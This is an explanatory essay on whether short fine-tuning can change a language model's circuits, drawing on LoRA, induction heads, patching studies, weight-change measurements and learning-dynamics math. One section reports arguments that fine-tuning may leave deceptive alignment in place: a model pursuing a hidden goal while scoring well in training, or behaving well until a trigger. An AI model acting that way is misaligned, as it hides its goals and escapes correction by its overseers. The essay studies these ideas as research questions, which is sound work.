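# Can fine-tuning change a model's computational structures when it is a small fraction of training?

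## What fine-tuning changes and what counts as a computational structure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is any later training that updates the pretrained model's weights. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

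Fine-tuning has usually been much shorter than pretraining. Can it still change the computations that formed during pretraining, or does it mostly change when they run and how much they affect the output? This matters because developers rely on fine-tuning to make models safe, and they judge the result largely by how the models behave in tests. If fine-tuning leaves an unwanted computation in place and only keeps it from affecting the output, the unwanted behavior may return under an unusual prompt or after a little more training.

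### Weights, loss and the phases of training

The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. In pretraining, the loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

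The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers also rescale the step, but the principle holds. Training is often pictured as walking downhill on a loss landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a place on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there. The landscape depends on the data and the training objective, so it changes when developers switch from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the weights start where pretraining left them.

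In supervised fine-tuning, the new data are prompts paired with the responses that developers want. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the process as a move from pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, through repeated gradient steps that maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired response. This is the pretraining rule again, applied only to the tokens of the response. Reinforcement learning, the other main kind of fine-tuning, supplies no fixed response. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards them (a program that checks a sum, say, or a second model that predicts human ratings), and the gradient steps make highly rewarded answers more probable. Post-training is the collective name for all the fine-tuning stages between pretraining and release, and its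 share of the total compute is no longer always small.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu and colleagues' low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted matrix is $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3. A square GPT-3 matrix of width 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank one hold 24,576 in total. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they adapted RoBERTa-base by training 0.3 million parameters and reached an average score of 87.2. Earlier work had reported 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million parameters.

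The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's computation. Once training ends, developers can add $BA$ into $W_0$, and the merged matrix may differ from the original in every entry. The rank limits how many independent directions the update reads from and writes to, but one direction can be enough to redirect a computation that depends on it. The GLUE result shows how few trained parameters those tasks need, but not how much the model's internal computation changes.

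### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, which in almost all cases they do not understand. The learned weights implement algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. A model's computational structure is this internal arrangement of features, circuits and the connections between them.

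Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers that its components output while processing a text). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask not only for a correlation but also that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the related behavior. Individual neurons rarely match single features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note the same problem with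 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that performs an identifiable task, and the mechanism is the procedure that the circuit carries out.

The standard small example is the induction head. If a text mentions an invented person, Zorvan Pelk, and "Zorvan" appears again some lines later, the model can predict "Pelk" even though the name never appeared in training. (Assume that each name is one token.) Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. At every position, the first head attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream, so the position of "Pelk" carries the information "preceded by Zorvan". At the second "Zorvan", the other head matches the current token against this information, attends to "Pelk", and copies it, which raises the score of "Pelk" as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction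 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the position of "Pelk" and the second "Zorvan" initially have no information in common to match.

In the example, "preceded by Zorvan" is a feature, the two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, and "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is the mechanism. Strictly, only the second head is an "induction head." *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, a head that passes is applying a general rule rather than recalling a memorized phrase.

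It is less certain how much induction heads contribute to a model's abilities. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but mostly correlational for large models. The example does not depend on this claim, which is much larger than the copying rule.

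### Four grades of change

Suppose that after fine-tuning the model no longer completes the second "Zorvan" with "Pelk". This change in behavior can be detected from the model's outputs alone. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) define a behavioral shift as a change in some measured rate, between two versions of a model, that exceeds a chosen threshold. They argue that detecting a shift does not explain it. Studying only the fine-tuned version does not explain it either, because anything found there may also have been in the original. A model's components can also change while the algorithm they carry out stays the same. Barez and colleagues cite work that found this across successive checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

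Every gradient step changes the computation in a literal sense, because it changes the weights. But some changes go deeper than others, and it is useful to distinguish four grades of depth.

The mildest change is reweighting an existing circuit. Both heads do what they did before, over the same connection, and only the strengths differ. The second head still attends to "Pelk", but its output now adds half as much to the score, so some other token has the highest score.

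Rewiring existing components goes further. It keeps the heads but changes the connections among them. Suppose the earlier text contains "Zorvan Pelk arrived", and some other early head already marks each position with the token two places back. If fine-tuning shifts the second head to read that mark, then when "Zorvan" appears again, the second head will attend to "arrived" and the model will continue "Zorvan arrived". The model now follows a new procedure without having gained a head.

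Fine-tuning builds a new circuit when it makes components perform a computation together that they did not perform before. For example, if a model with no induction behavior gained an induction circuit, one attention head would record which token preceded each token, and another would search those records for a match to the current token. The model could then complete repeated random sequences, which it could not do before.

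Deleting an old circuit removes the marking or the matching, so the second head no longer attends to "Pelk". Amplifying that head's output does not restore "Pelk", because the copied information is missing. This contrast with reweighting is the most important one for safety, because a reweighted model also fails to print "Pelk" but can still find it.

The boundaries between these grades are gradual. ConnConnection strengths in a network are continuous, so rewiring is a reweighting that raises a connection from near zero to a substantial strength. A circuit running at one percent of its old strength is gone for most purposes, though a short retraining might restore it. Deciding whether fine-tuning has changed a structure therefore requires a threshold. It also requires a level of description, because two heads can stay connected while the features passed between them change.

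Grades can also occur together. Barez and colleagues mention induction heads that turn, during training, into heads that encode the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Those heads leave one circuit and join another. A wrapper is a small learned change that alters when or how an existing capability is expressed but leaves the capability in place. It could be a mere reweighting, or a small new circuit on top of an intact old one. So fine-tuning can build something new in a model while the original computation is still there. The question is which grades a comparatively short fine-tuning phase can reach, and which it reaches in practice.

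### How researchers look for a change

Probing is the least resource-intensive method. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. For the induction circuit, it would be trained to predict the preceding token from the activations at each position. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that any later component uses it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to read it. A very flexible probe can fit almost any labels, so careful studies also train it on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. Barez and colleagues explain that the directions that encode features drift during training, so a probe fitted to one checkpoint becomes less accurate on another. A probe trained on the pretrained model can therefore fail on the fine-tuned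 one even when the information is still there.

Ablation disables a component, often by setting its output to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers zeroed all the induction heads of three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little, which suggests that the induction heads in particular mattered. The largest model's remaining ability points to a weakness of ablation, since other components may supply an answer by another route. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found such a route in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). When they ablated the heads that copy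 single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word, because a separate set of heads copies whole units of meaning. Damage after an ablation is therefore good evidence that a model depends on a component, but a model may show no damage even when it normally uses the component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activations instead of erasing them. Researchers record the activations on one input, insert them into a run on another, and let the model compute the rest. If $M$ is the score of the correct answer, the component's effect is $M$ in the normal run minus $M$ in the patched run. For example, researchers could record the second head's output on a text about Zorvan Quill and insert it into a run on the text about Zorvan Pelk. If the prediction moves toward "Quill", the head was carrying the copied name.

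Patching also works between two versions of one model. Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. The original model recommended immediate care in 29 percent of 93 urgent cases, and the fine-tuned model did so significantly less often. A placebo model, fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change. Copying the original's activations at the third-to-last layer into the model trained on bad advice raised its rate by 11.8 percentage points, and copying in the other direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points. Patching an early layer did not significantly restore the rate. This is causal evidence, which many comparisons lack, but it is coarse because the residual stream at a late layer sums everything the earlier layers wrote. The patch shows that the difference exists by that depth, but not which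 component produced it or by which grade of change.

Circuit discovery automates patching and applies it to a network's connections. One method, ACDC, works backward from the output, patching each connection in turn and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. The remaining connections count as the circuit. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can compare the circuits that either method finds before and after fine-tuning. In principle, this comparison can distinguish reweighting, where the same connections appear at different strengths, from rewiring, where the connections themselves differ. But the circuits are approximate. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioral variance, so a pathway missing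 from one circuit may still exist in the model.

Model diffing, the comparison of features between two models, does not require researchers to pick a task in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large dictionary. When trained on both models at once, it shows which features have become more or less active. In the medical experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues found that a feature for diet and long-term risk had become more active and one for acute injuries and burns had become less active. A feature for poisoning and traumatic injury had also become more active, so the labels do not show a clear pattern. Eight of the 20 most changed features had weakened, and none of the eight were among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active, so a study of that model alone would have missed them.

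A feature that appears only after fine-tuning may be a new structure or an old feature whose direction has rotated, and current methods cannot tell the two apart. Barez and colleagues also report that crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for several models, can flag features as new when they are not. They advise treating such features as hypotheses that need further validation.

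## The argument that fine-tuning is too short to change structure

Pretraining can take hundreds of thousands of gradient steps, while fine-tuning has often taken a few thousand or fewer. If circuits need something like the longer period to form, a short fine-tuning run should not build many new ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Useful computational structure takes long training to form.
2. Fine-tuning is a small share of a model's training.
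3. Fine-tuning keeps the weights near their pretrained values, because developers use small learning rates and often add a penalty for leaving the original model.
4. A pretrained model already has circuits that do much of what the new task needs, and adjusting them lowers the loss sooner than building new ones.
5. Fine-tuning therefore mostly reuses existing circuits.

The first four statements are empirical, and each could be true of some models but not others. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that circuits form as slowly in fine-tuning as in pretraining. This may be false, because fine-tuning data concentrate on fewer tasks and training starts from a capable model.

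The penalty is most common in reinforcement learning, where training typically maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the output probabilities of the new and original models, KL measures how far apart these probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits internal change only indirectly, because it compares outputs and two different circuits can produce nearly the same probabilities.

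Gradient descent can adjust an existing circuit faster than it can build a new one, which supports the claim about reuse. Suppose a circuit has two parts in series, like the two heads of the induction circuit, and its effect on the output is the product $ab$ of their strengths. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to $b$, and vice versa. If both parts of an unbuilt circuit have strength 0.01, each receives a hundredth of the gradient it would receive if the other had strength 1, so the circuit grows slowly at first. An existing circuit avoids this slow start. Adjusting it can also reduce the gradient for building an alternative. With the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradient for that token's score has magnitude $1-p$. Once the adjusted circuit has raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, this magnitude has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01.

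Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has proposed the argument's conclusion as a hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing circuits and strengthens or weakens them, and builds few new ones. He suggested, among other tests, patching activations between the original and fine-tuned models to see whether a few components had changed a lot or all had changed a little. Because the hypothesis allows for rewiring, fine-tuning could still make a model follow a new procedure even if the hypothesis is right.

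### Early circuits that persist

Hebbar and Hubinger consider a broader version of the question in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. Under what they call "maximum path dependence", the circuits that form early largely determine the final model. Training never deletes these circuits outright, and the final model still uses them for the parts of the task they first solved. The model's high-level properties stay roughly constant through late training, so one can predict them by checking the model halfway through.

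At the opposite extreme, training often destroys circuits and replaces clumsy early ones with better ones, and the order of learning makes no difference. Hebbar and Hubinger "remain mostly agnostic" about which picture is right. They also admit to grouping several properties together on a guess that the properties are correlated.

This grouping matters for the evidence raised in the comments. One reader cited induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because they form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. That shows consistency between training runs, but it doesn't show whether a circuit survives later training, which is what matters for fine-tuning, because circuits could form at the same point in every run and still last forever.

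Even if path dependence were so strong that training never deleted early circuits, it would support only half of the argument. Fine-tuning could not remove those circuits, but it could still build new ones beside them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One experiment seemed to show that models need to learn little in fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. They were testing their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and learns in alignment which format to use with users. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI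 model trained on human feedback, in 65 percent.

Preference ratings turned out to be a weak test of capability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on the LIMA data and found that it solved 14.7 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. When fine-tuned instead on 1,000 math examples, the same model solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA-trained model's answers to these questions as better 84.4 percent of the time.

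Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, and found that accuracy rose roughly as a power of that number on math, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning questions. On math and multi-step questions, formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their results are evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for every task. The results are weaker evidence about whether circuits change, because a model may solve more problems by using an existing circuit more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that possibility open.

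Part of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, without measuring how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

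$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Under this form of the hypothesis, a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model scored 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without such a program, none of their three pretrained models scored above 29.6 percent. But the program length needed depends heavily on the target score. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes.

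This is good evidence that adapting a model can take little information, but a short program could still make a deep change. Some of the programs consist of compressed training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them. The length of such a program includes the examples but not the changes that gradient descent makes to the weights. A program with 100 examples would be short even if training on them built a new circuit.

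### Intrinsic dimension

An earlier result supports the argument from a different direction. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really has to choose. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

where $\theta_0^D$ is the full set of $D$ pretrained weights, $\theta^d$ is a much shorter list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over the full set. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90 percent of the score of full fine-tuning.

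For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. It was 774 on QQP, a similar test that uses pairs of questions and has about 100 times as many training examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the tasks' intrinsic dimension every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining, although the model had not been trained on the tasks' data. It also tended to be lower in larger models. The researchers interpret pretraining as compressing tasks, so that each needs only a short description relative to the pretrained weights.

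This fits the claim that fine-tuning draws on structure already in the model. But as with LoRA, training only a few numbers does not guarantee a small change in the computation. The tasks are also narrow, and a solution in a small subspace may differ from the one ordinary fine-tuning finds.

An update that changes few weights is easy to confuse with one that is low-rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters in ten models, but that the updates to almost every weight matrix were nearly full-rank, meaning they could act in nearly every direction available to the matrix. This is consistent with the result of Aghajanyan and colleagues, because a random projection of 207 numbers can also produce full-rank changes.

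Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, give more direct evidence that a model's existing structure can be enough for a new task. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, by learning which pretrained weights to set to zero, leaving the rest unchanged apart from a small output layer for each task. Performance on the GLUE language tests fell little with 1 to 40 percent of the weights removed, so deleting connections was nearly enough to adapt the model. The experiment shows that such solutions exist, but ordinary fine-tuning can arrive at different ones.

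### How far the weights can move

The claim that fine-tuning keeps the weights near their starting point can be checked with arithmetic. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step:

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ is their typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If recent gradients agree, the ratio is close to 1 and the weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, but it moves less if they conflict. The sum of the learning rates over a run is therefore a rough limit on how far any weight can move.

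| Training run | Average learning rate | Steps | Rough limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative pretraining | 0.00015 | 500,000 | 75 |
| Illustrative fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| LIMA, first 10 epochs | 0.000007 | about 310 | 0.002 |

The LIMA row is based on Zhou and colleagues' settings. They trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 32 for 15 epochs (passes through the data), lowering the learning rate linearly from 0.00001 to 0.000001. They chose their final model from between the 5th and 10th epochs.

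The limit is approximate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives a worst-case step of ten times the learning rate under common Adam settings. Real steps are usually much smaller. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, found no step above about 1.2 times the learning rate in a search over varied gradients. It also found that many steps have no effect when the weights are stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Neighboring bf16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 0.00001, rounding erased at least 96 percent of updates.

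The illustrative fine-tuning run has a budget of 0.03, which is 2,500 times smaller than the pretraining budget but still larger than a typical language model weight, at about 0.02. That is enough to move such a weight past zero, so the budget alone does not rule out structural change. The pretraining budget of 75 is thousands of times larger than the weights, which means that most pretraining steps must cancel one another. If every step went in a random direction, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Pretraining would then move a weight by about 0.1 and fine-tuning by about 0.0005, a ratio of roughly 190.

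Adam also weakens the mechanical argument for reusing existing circuits. It divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. An unbuilt circuit's hundredfold disadvantage may therefore largely disappear, unless its gradients are small compared with the noise from other examples.

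Measured changes are well below the illustrative budget. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, compared several fine-tuned models with their pretrained originals and found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, about a tenth of a typical weight. They could reset a random 90 percent of these changes to zero and scale up the rest to compensate, with little loss of performance. They also tested a model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. After this much longer training, the model's weights often differed from those of the original Llama 2 by more than 0.01, and resetting just 10 percent of the changes cut its score on a coding test from 63.4 percent to zero.

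Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning unlocks existing abilities rather than adding new ones, but their experiment shows only that the changes to the weights are small and redundant. Randomly resetting some of those changes and rescaling the rest keeps each layer's average output the same, so a new circuit spread over many weights could also survive.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured how far fine-tuning moved BERT by summing the absolute differences between the two models' weights. Fine-tuned models were between 0.1 (after 234 steps) and 3.3 (after 36,816 steps) from the pretrained model, which was about 41 from a random initialization. The longest run therefore covered about a twelfth of the pretraining distance, far more than one part in 2,500. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also found larger changes with longer training in newer models, reporting moderate changes after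 2 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on math and extremely large ones after 32.

Reinforcement learning tends to move the weights even less than supervised fine-tuning does. With the same amount of data and number of steps, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a relative weight change of about 0.0014 in two models after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured about 0.001 in a 14-billion-parameter model, where no weight moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of its weight matrix.

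Counts of changed weights are less informative than distances because they depend heavily on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98 percent of parameters had changed in every post-trained version of one 14-billion-parameter model, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allowed for bf16 rounding and found that between 36 and 92 percent of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, while usually less than 19 percent did after supervised fine-tuning.

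Small changes to individual weights can add up to a large change in what a neuron does. For example, suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and weights of about 0.02 with random signs. Its total input is typically about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 1.3$. If every weight shifts by 0.002 in the direction that matches one particular pattern of inputs, the total for that pattern rises by $4096 \times 0.002 = 8.2$, more than six times the typical total. The neuron now responds strongly to a pattern that previously had little effect on it. Real updates are not perfectly aligned, but gradient descent pushes weights in coordinated directions. The measurements are therefore evidence that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights, but not that circuits stay the same.

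### What the argument implies for alignment

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits, undesirable structures formed in pretraining are likely to survive. Mark Xu's *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (2021) applies a version of this idea to deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the training objective and does well in training only because that serves its own goal. Xu argues that if pretraining produced such a model, it would already understand most of the training setup and would probably have predicted fine-tuning. It could work out the new objective and score well on it before gradient descent changed its goal, so fine-tuning would very likely leave it deceptive.

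Xu thinks that fine-tuning could also make an honest model deceptive. Suppose developers take a model whose actual goal is the pretraining loss and fine-tune it to win human approval. Replacing its goal would be about as hard as teaching approval from scratch. But the model already understands human approval from its pretraining data, so it could use that understanding to score well while keeping its old goal. This argument applies the claim about reusing circuits to goals. Xu also considers a third possibility, a model whose goal is to follow whatever it represents as the training objective. Fine-tuning would have to redirect that representation, and he expects a capable model to identify the new objective faster than gradient descent could redirect the representation.

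He compares pretraining followed by fine-tuning with training on the final task alone, and assumes that both routes produce equally capable models. He doubts that assumption, and allows that pretraining may still be good for alignment overall.

The argument also assumes that pretraining yields a model that optimizes for the pretraining loss, and a commenter on Xu's post rejected this for language models. When a model generates text, there is no correct next token to compare its output with, so the loss is undefined. The commenter thought that gradient descent instead produces a bundle of heuristics whose probabilities match human text well, but that Xu's reasoning might still apply to a model pretrained with reinforcement learning on one task and fine-tuned on another. Under this objection, models pretrained to predict text do not have the goal that fine-tuning was supposed to leave in place.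 An unwanted circuit could still survive fine-tuning, since that requires no goal, and experiments on wrappers test this directly.

*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post about LIMA, makes a related argument that does not assume the model has a goal. A pretrained model has learned to predict many kinds of writer, including deceptive ones. A small set of good answers could come from an honest writer or from a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so fine-tuning on those answers does little to make the model favor one over the other. According to the post, this argument does not apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that stops the model from being a pure predictor. LIMA's safety results were mixed. With 13 safety examples in its training data, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of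 the 10 with malicious intent. The failures are not necessarily evidence of a deceptive writer, because 13 examples may have covered too few cases.

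## The objection that fine-tuning is a different optimization problem

A critic can accept that circuits form slowly in pretraining and that fine-tuning is short, yet still doubt that fine-tuning leaves circuits unchanged. Fine-tuning starts from a fluent model instead of random weights, uses data about a few tasks instead of text about nearly everything, and minimizes a different loss from pretraining's error in predicting that text. The speed at which circuits form in pretraining therefore may not predict how quickly fine-tuning can change them, and fine-tuning's share of training time would then be the wrong measure of its effect.

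Slow change late in pretraining is particularly weak evidence about fine-tuning. By then the model predicts its corpus about as well as it can, so the gradients from different examples largely cancel and the weights make little progress. A new loss can make the gradients point in similar directions again. Pretraining may also never have rewarded the structure in question. For example, a circuit that recognizes a harmful request and starts a refusal may do little to help predict web pages. If so, its absence after trillions of tokens is no evidence of how quickly it would form under a loss that rewards it.

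Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* that fine-tuning on a task differs from ordinary training on that task only in the initial weights. So the length of pretraining affects fine-tuning only through those weights. For very simple networks, researchers can calculate exactly how much better initial weights speed up learning.

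### How the starting strength affects the speed of learning

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, which only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. From suitable starting weights, a two-layer linear network learns as a set of independent connections. Like the two-part circuit in the argument for reuse, each connection has a strength $u = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights in the two layers. The training data determine its target strength $s$.

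Suppose that a share $p$ of the data bears on the connection, so that it contributes $\frac{p}{2}(s-ab)^2$ to the average loss. With very small gradient steps, the two weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,a\,(s-ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\frac{db}{dt} + b\frac{da}{dt} = 2pu(s-u)$$

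Saxe and colleagues write this equation without $p$. The factor appears here because examples unrelated to the connection contribute nothing to its gradient.

Growth is proportional to $u$, so a connection that barely exists barely grows. It is also proportional to $s-u$, the distance left to the target, so it slows down again at the end. The strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau near zero, a steep rise and a gradual leveling off. Solving the equation gives the time the connection takes to grow from $u_0$ to $u_1$:

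$$t = \frac{1}{2ps}\,\ln\frac{u_1(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_1)}$$

With $s = p = 1$, the time to reach 90 percent of the target depends on the starting strength as follows:

| Starting strength | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |

Training finishes a partly built connection quickly. If pretraining has left a connection at a tenth of its target strength, fine-tuning takes 2.2 units of time to finish it, about a quarter of the time it would take starting from almost nothing. Someone who estimated fine-tuning time from how long pretraining takes to build a whole connection would therefore greatly overestimate it.

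An absent connection still has to get through the plateau. Starting from 0.000001, it takes 5.8 of its 8.0 units of time to reach 0.1, and for most of that time the model's outputs hardly change. If fine-tuning stops on the plateau, there is almost nothing for a behavioral test to detect. The size of the head start from pretraining depends on the tasks. Saxe and colleagues also analyzed pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and found that connections start fine-tuning near full strength only if the structures of the two tasks match.

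The same equation describes what happens when fine-tuning penalizes an old connection. With a target of zero it becomes $du/dt = -2pu^2$, and the time to fall from $u_0$ to $u_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2p}\left(\frac{1}{u_1} - \frac{1}{u_0}\right)$$

With $p = 1$, a connection of strength 1 falls to 0.1 in 4.5 units but takes 49.5 to fall to 0.01. If training then restores the original target, the connection grows from 0.01 back to 0.9 in 3.4 units (see table). In this model, a short run can weaken an old connection, but erasing it takes far longer. If none of the fine-tuning data bear on the connection, $p$ is zero and the connection doesn't change.

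### Concentrated data

Learning time depends only logarithmically on the starting strength, so raising that strength from 0.000001 to 0.1 speeds up learning by less than a factor of four. The share of relevant data, $p$, has a much larger effect, because doubling it halves the learning time. The critic's best point is therefore that fine-tuning can raise $p$ enormously.

Suppose that 10 million of a model's 10 trillion pretraining tokens, or one in a million, are relevant to some task. A fine-tuning set of 50 million tokens, all relevant to that task, adds only 0.0005 percent to the total number of training tokens but contains five times as much relevant data as the pretraining corpus.

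Fine-tuning's lower learning rates offset part of this advantage. Time in the formula corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is 75 for pretraining and 0.03 for fine-tuning in the two illustrative runs compared earlier. Multiplying each by its share of relevant data gives 0.000075 for pretraining and 0.03 for fine-tuning. Under plain gradient descent, fine-tuning would therefore push on this connection 400 times as hard as all of pretraining did.

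Adam could reverse that result, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. If only the relevant data produce a gradient for some weight, a smaller $p$ shrinks the gradient and its typical size equally, so the division cancels the effect of $p$. Fine-tuning's push is then 2,500 times weaker than pretraining's. Most weights in a language model probably serve many tasks, so the typical size of their gradients depends largely on other data, and Adam cancels only part of the effect. The true ratio probably lies between these two extremes, which differ by a factor of a million.

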